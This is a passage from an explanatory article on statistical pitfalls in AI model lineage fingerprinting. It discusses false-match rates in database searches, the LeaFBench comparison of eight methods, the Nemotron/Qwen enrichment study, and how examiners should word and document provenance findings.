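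The 31% figure is probably too high for a real scan. Closely related bases, such as two versions of Mistral-7B, tend to produce the same false matches. modelDNA also can't fully compare models with different numbers of layers. The 55 models in its public family tree form 1,485 pairs, but only 475 of them had compatible depths. If 12 of the 37 bases had the same depth as the suspect, the formula would give 11% instead of 31%.

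It is better to measure the false-match rate per model directly. The examiner can run the complete scan on models whose separate training is well documented and record each model's highest score against any base. These highest scores are the right background distribution for a search, because scores from single pairs make a search look more reliable than it is.

### When searching weakens a match

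Forensic statisticians have had a similar dispute about DNA databases. Stockmarr argued that searching a larger database weakens the evidence from a match, while Balding argued that the match keeps its value. According to *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, each is right under different conditions, depending on nq, the number of comparisons multiplied by the false positive rate. The search has little effect on the value of a match when nq is far below one, but most matches may be coincidences when it is far above one.

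Checking the 950 models in the example against 37 bases takes 35,150 comparisons. At a false-positive rate of 1% per comparison, nq is about 350. But when Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B against its fine-tunes, the independence test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. Such a result is still convincing after multiplying the p-value by 35,150 to account for the size of the search. This is a good reason to use a fast similarity scan to find candidates and an exact test to confirm them.

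A second test helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the examiner retests the 295 wrongly flagged models and the 47.5 derivatives with a second test that also detects 95% of derivatives. If it wrongly confirms 1% of the false matches, about 94% of the remaining flags will be right. If the two tests share a weakness and the second confirms half of the false matches, only about 23% will be right.

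Many tools measure nearly the same thing, so they are likely to share weaknesses. Cisco's layer energy profile compares the overall size of the weights in each layer, and modelDNA's standard-deviation curves largely measure this too. Both tools also use the cosine similarity of normalization vectors, a measure that gave a misleading result in the Solar Open dispute. Agreement between the two tools on these signals is therefore weak confirmation.

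The documentation sometimes makes it hard to tell whether two signals overlap. Cisco's launch post describes its WVC signal as a direct comparison of weight values, for which unrelated models should score near zero. The software's documentation describes WVC as a comparison of statistical summaries of each layer, which can be similar in unrelated models. An examiner who wants to rely on WVC should check the code and measure how unrelated models score.

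### How much a clean benchmark shows

In the LineageBench results, modelDNA had no false positives in 107 unrelated pairs. The highest false positive rate compatible with this at 95% confidence is the value of e for which

(1 − e)¹⁰⁷ = 0.05,

or about 2.8%. If the true rate per comparison were that high, a search of 37 bases would wrongly flag nearly two thirds of unrelated models. The real rate may be far lower, but this benchmark is too small to establish that. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 3,700 would take about 11,000 independent pairs without an error.

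The 107 pairs are not independent either, because they come from only 21 models. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) warns that simple proportions are not enough to estimate error rates from dependent observations. If the pairs carried only as much information as 21 independent ones, the upper limit would be 13%.

Unresolved cases also affect the reported error rate. In a study of handwriting comparison, examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples from different writers and wrongly attributed the samples to the same writer in 114 of them, a rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022) argued in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* for leaving out the 547 inconclusive decisions, which raises the rate to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) replied in *Reply to Kukucka* that they had counted inconclusive decisions as neither errors nor correct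 answers, and had already reported the higher rate alongside others.

Both rates are useful. The lower one is the chance that a person who did not write the sample is falsely matched to it, and the higher one is how often examiners were wrong when they reached a conclusion. A lineage tool could have a low false positive rate just because it abstains often, so an audit should report the numbers of matches, non-matches and abstentions separately.

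The two sides also disagreed about whether to count a wrong "probably" as an error. The same question applies to modelDNA's "same family, unresolved" verdict, because one unrelated pair in LineageBench scored high enough to receive it. Counting that verdict as an error would change the result from zero errors in 107 to one.

### LeaFBench

Shao and colleagues compare eight methods on the same benchmark, LeaFBench. It contains 149 versions of seven base models: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma 2 2B and TinyLlama 1.1B. By the survey's count, the versions cover 13 kinds of modification. Some change the weights, such as fine-tuning, quantization, merging and distillation. Others change only how someone runs the model, such as adding a system prompt or supplying retrieved documents.

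The researchers compared each of 13 source models with all 149 versions, for a total of 1,937 pairs. The source models included pretrained and instruction-tuned ones, since a developer may want to protect either. The running times come from a smaller test of four models from the Qwen2.5-7B family on two consumer graphics cards.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Detected at 1% false positives | Time |
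|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | products of weights | 0.994 | 94.3% | 50 s |
| Standard-deviation curves | weights | 0.995 | 99.2% | 44 s |
| REEF | activations | 0.896 | 63.4% | 44 s |
| Gradient | statistics of gradients | 0.798 | 37.4% | 110 s |
| LLMmap | answers to chosen prompts | 0.632 | 25.3% | 78 s |
| MET | distributions of answers | 0.654 | 35.6% | 75 s |
| SEF | average meaning of answers | 0.581 | 28.2% | 19 min |
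| TRAP | answers to optimised prompts | 0.712 | 22.7% | 3 h |

The two methods that use weights directly were clearly the best. Both had perfect AUROCs for 12 of the 13 source models, and all their ranking errors involved TinyLlama. Their AUROCs were at least 0.98 for every type of weight modification. REEF did well on instruction-tuned models and adapters, but its AUROC fell to about 0.85 on other fine-tunes, quantized copies and distilled models.

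The methods that use only outputs were too unreliable for a large audit. For general fine-tunes, their AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.62, not much better than guessing. They also did worse when the source was a pretrained model than when it was instruction-tuned. TRAP's AUROC was 0.545 for the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and 0.839 for the instruction-tuned version. Shao and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models give more consistent answers, which makes them easier to recognise.

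AUROC can be misleading for an audit, where the detection rate at a low false positive rate matters more. TRAP had a higher AUROC than MET but detected fewer derivatives at a 1% false positive rate. Even MET would find only about 18 of the 50 derivatives in the 1,000-model example.

LeaFBench is probably easier than a real hub for the weight-based methods. It does not include models that were pruned to a smaller shape or expanded into mixture-of-experts models, and AWM reports that the standard-deviation curves missed many models of those kinds. Most of LeaFBench's unrelated pairs also come from different model families. A fairer test of false positives would include more pairs of independently trained models with the same design, such as OpenLLaMA and Llama 2.

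Both weight-based methods had AUROCs of 1.000 for the distilled models in LeaFBench. A student trained from its own random weights has no weight link to its teacher, so these models must have started from the source model's weights. The methods also scored perfectly for six of the seven instruction-tuned source models, even though a similarity score can't reliably separate such a model's children from its siblings. This suggests that LeaFBench counts the whole family as related, so it measures how well a method identifies a model's family rather than its particular parent.

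### Nemotron and Qwen

LeaFBench tests methods on individual pairs of models. In August 2026, Chang and colleagues at Cisco and VAIL published a study of a whole family, NVIDIA's Nemotron. They chose it because NVIDIA's documentation lists three kinds of base weights: Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and NVIDIA's own. Some Nemotron models have lineages that involve several companies. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, for example, comes from a DeepSeek model that was itself built on Qwen.

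The researchers used two methods. Cisco's compared the weights of 184 models, and VAIL's compared the output behaviour of 1,159. For each Nemotron model, they found the most similar models in the catalogue (15 for Cisco and 100 for VAIL) and calculated what share of these neighbours were Qwen models. Enrichment is that share divided by the share of Qwen models in the whole catalogue:

enrichment = observed share / catalogue share.

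For Nemotron models with documented Qwen ancestry, Cisco's method gave a ratio of 20.9% / 12.0% = 1.74 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02), and VAIL's gave 28.1% / 14.9% = 1.89 (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 2.24). The table shows the average share of Qwen neighbours for each type of Nemotron model.

| Documented base weights | Cisco (weights) | VAIL (behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
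| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order the documentation predicts. Google's models, which have no documented Qwen weights, had about as many Qwen neighbours as expected by chance, and Meta's had far fewer. The result is therefore not just due to the large number of Qwen models in the catalogues.

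NVIDIA's own base models were no closer to Qwen than expected in their weights, but somewhat closer than expected in their behaviour. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to produce synthetic training data, which could explain the difference between the two methods' results. Chang and colleagues reasonably leave the cause open, because the two catalogues also contain different models.

The group averages are weak evidence about any single model. In Cisco's results, an average share of 20.9% means about three Qwen models among the 15 nearest neighbours, compared with about two expected by chance. Individual shares ranged from 7% to 33% both for models built on Qwen and for models built on NVIDIA's own weights. In VAIL's results, at least one documented descendant of Qwen had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours. An examiner who relied on this measure would miss real descendants and misidentify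 unrelated models as descendants.

The study is best understood as a check that the measurements agree with NVIDIA's documents. The researchers used the documents to assign models to groups, so they did not independently establish any model's parent. A more direct test for individual models would measure how often the documented parent ranks first among all candidates.

The p-values of 0.00001 and 0.00002 also call for some caution, because they come from shuffling the models among the three groups as if the models were independent. Many belong to the same series, such as the four sizes of OpenReasoning-Nemotron, and probably share a training recipe. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may understate this dependence. The study still supports using fingerprints to choose which models to examine more closely.

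### Models that a scan can't assess

A scan can find a parent only if the parent is in the database. modelDNA has 37 reference models, and Cisco's kit launched with about 150. These are mostly foundation models, so a scan tends to find the root of a family instead of the immediate parent. For example, a scan could detect the alleged copying in the Llama3-V dispute only if the database included MiniCPM as well as Llama 3. An examiner auditing licences should therefore add popular derivatives to the database, although each addition creates another chance of a false match.

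File formats cause other gaps. modelDNA can't unpack the four-bit weights in GPTQ or AWQ files. It also can't read models that are available only in PyTorch's older .bin format, which excluded four of the 41 bases that Bin Adil and Aamir planned to include. Converting the files would solve these problems, but it requires downloading the whole model, and opening an untrusted .bin file can run harmful code unless the examiner takes precautions.

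Adding or removing layers is more serious because it can make a tool return "no match" for a true descendant, as modelDNA did for SOLAR-10.7B. The examiner should use a method that can align different layers, such as GhostSpec, on any model with an unusual number of layers.

Tools also differ in how they handle signals that they can't compute. Cisco's tool leaves them out and gives the remaining signals more weight, while modelDNA replaces each one with its average for unrelated models. Suppose a tool averages five signals equally, but only two are available and both are 0.9. The score is 0.9 if the tool leaves out the other three, but 0.54 if it replaces each with an average of 0.3. Neither score is based on all five signals, so the examiner should report which signals were available alongside the score.

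Deliberate evasion has defeated many published fingerprints, so a clean scan can't clear a developer who had a reason to hide a model's origin.

### Wording a finding

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another's. This wording is suitably cautious, but it can suggest a direction of derivation that the test did not measure. An examiner who has tested only for a shared starting point should report only that.

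Vanderplas and colleagues recommend reporting how many database entries an examiner searched, how many the search returned and how many the examiner then compared by hand. A finding about two invented models might read:

> A scan compared Model B with 37 base models and returned two candidates, Model A and one other. The examiner then compared the full weights of both with Model B. The independence test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for Model A and 0.41 for the other candidate. This is very strong evidence that Models A and B share a starting point, but the test does not show which came first. Model A's developer published its weights five months before Model B appeared, which supports descent from A, but the examiner has not ruled out an earlier common ancestor. The finding does not cover Model B's image encoder, its training data or whether its developer complied with Model A's licence.

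The full report should also identify the exact files by hash, define "related", and give the software version, settings and background scores. The examiner should keep copies of the files where licences allow, since an uploader can replace or delete the originals. If the database changes over time, the report should give its version too. Bin Adil and Aamir update theirs weekly, so the same scan could return different candidates a month later.

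The accused developer should get all of this before publication and be able to repeat the comparison without special access. A modelDNA comparison is fairly easy to repeat, because the tool samples the same positions every time and anyone can run it with a fixed version of the database. Chang and colleagues' study is harder to repeat in full because, although Cisco's software is public, the study identifies VAIL's only by an internal version number.

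Repeating the calculation can reveal a wrong file or a software error, but not a badly chosen background distribution. The developer should therefore also be able to propose other unrelated models for comparison and provide early checkpoints. This need not cause much delay; Upstage presented its logs and checkpoints the day after Ko accused it of copying GLM. If the examiner and the developer still disagree, the published finding should include the developer's results and the files needed to check them.
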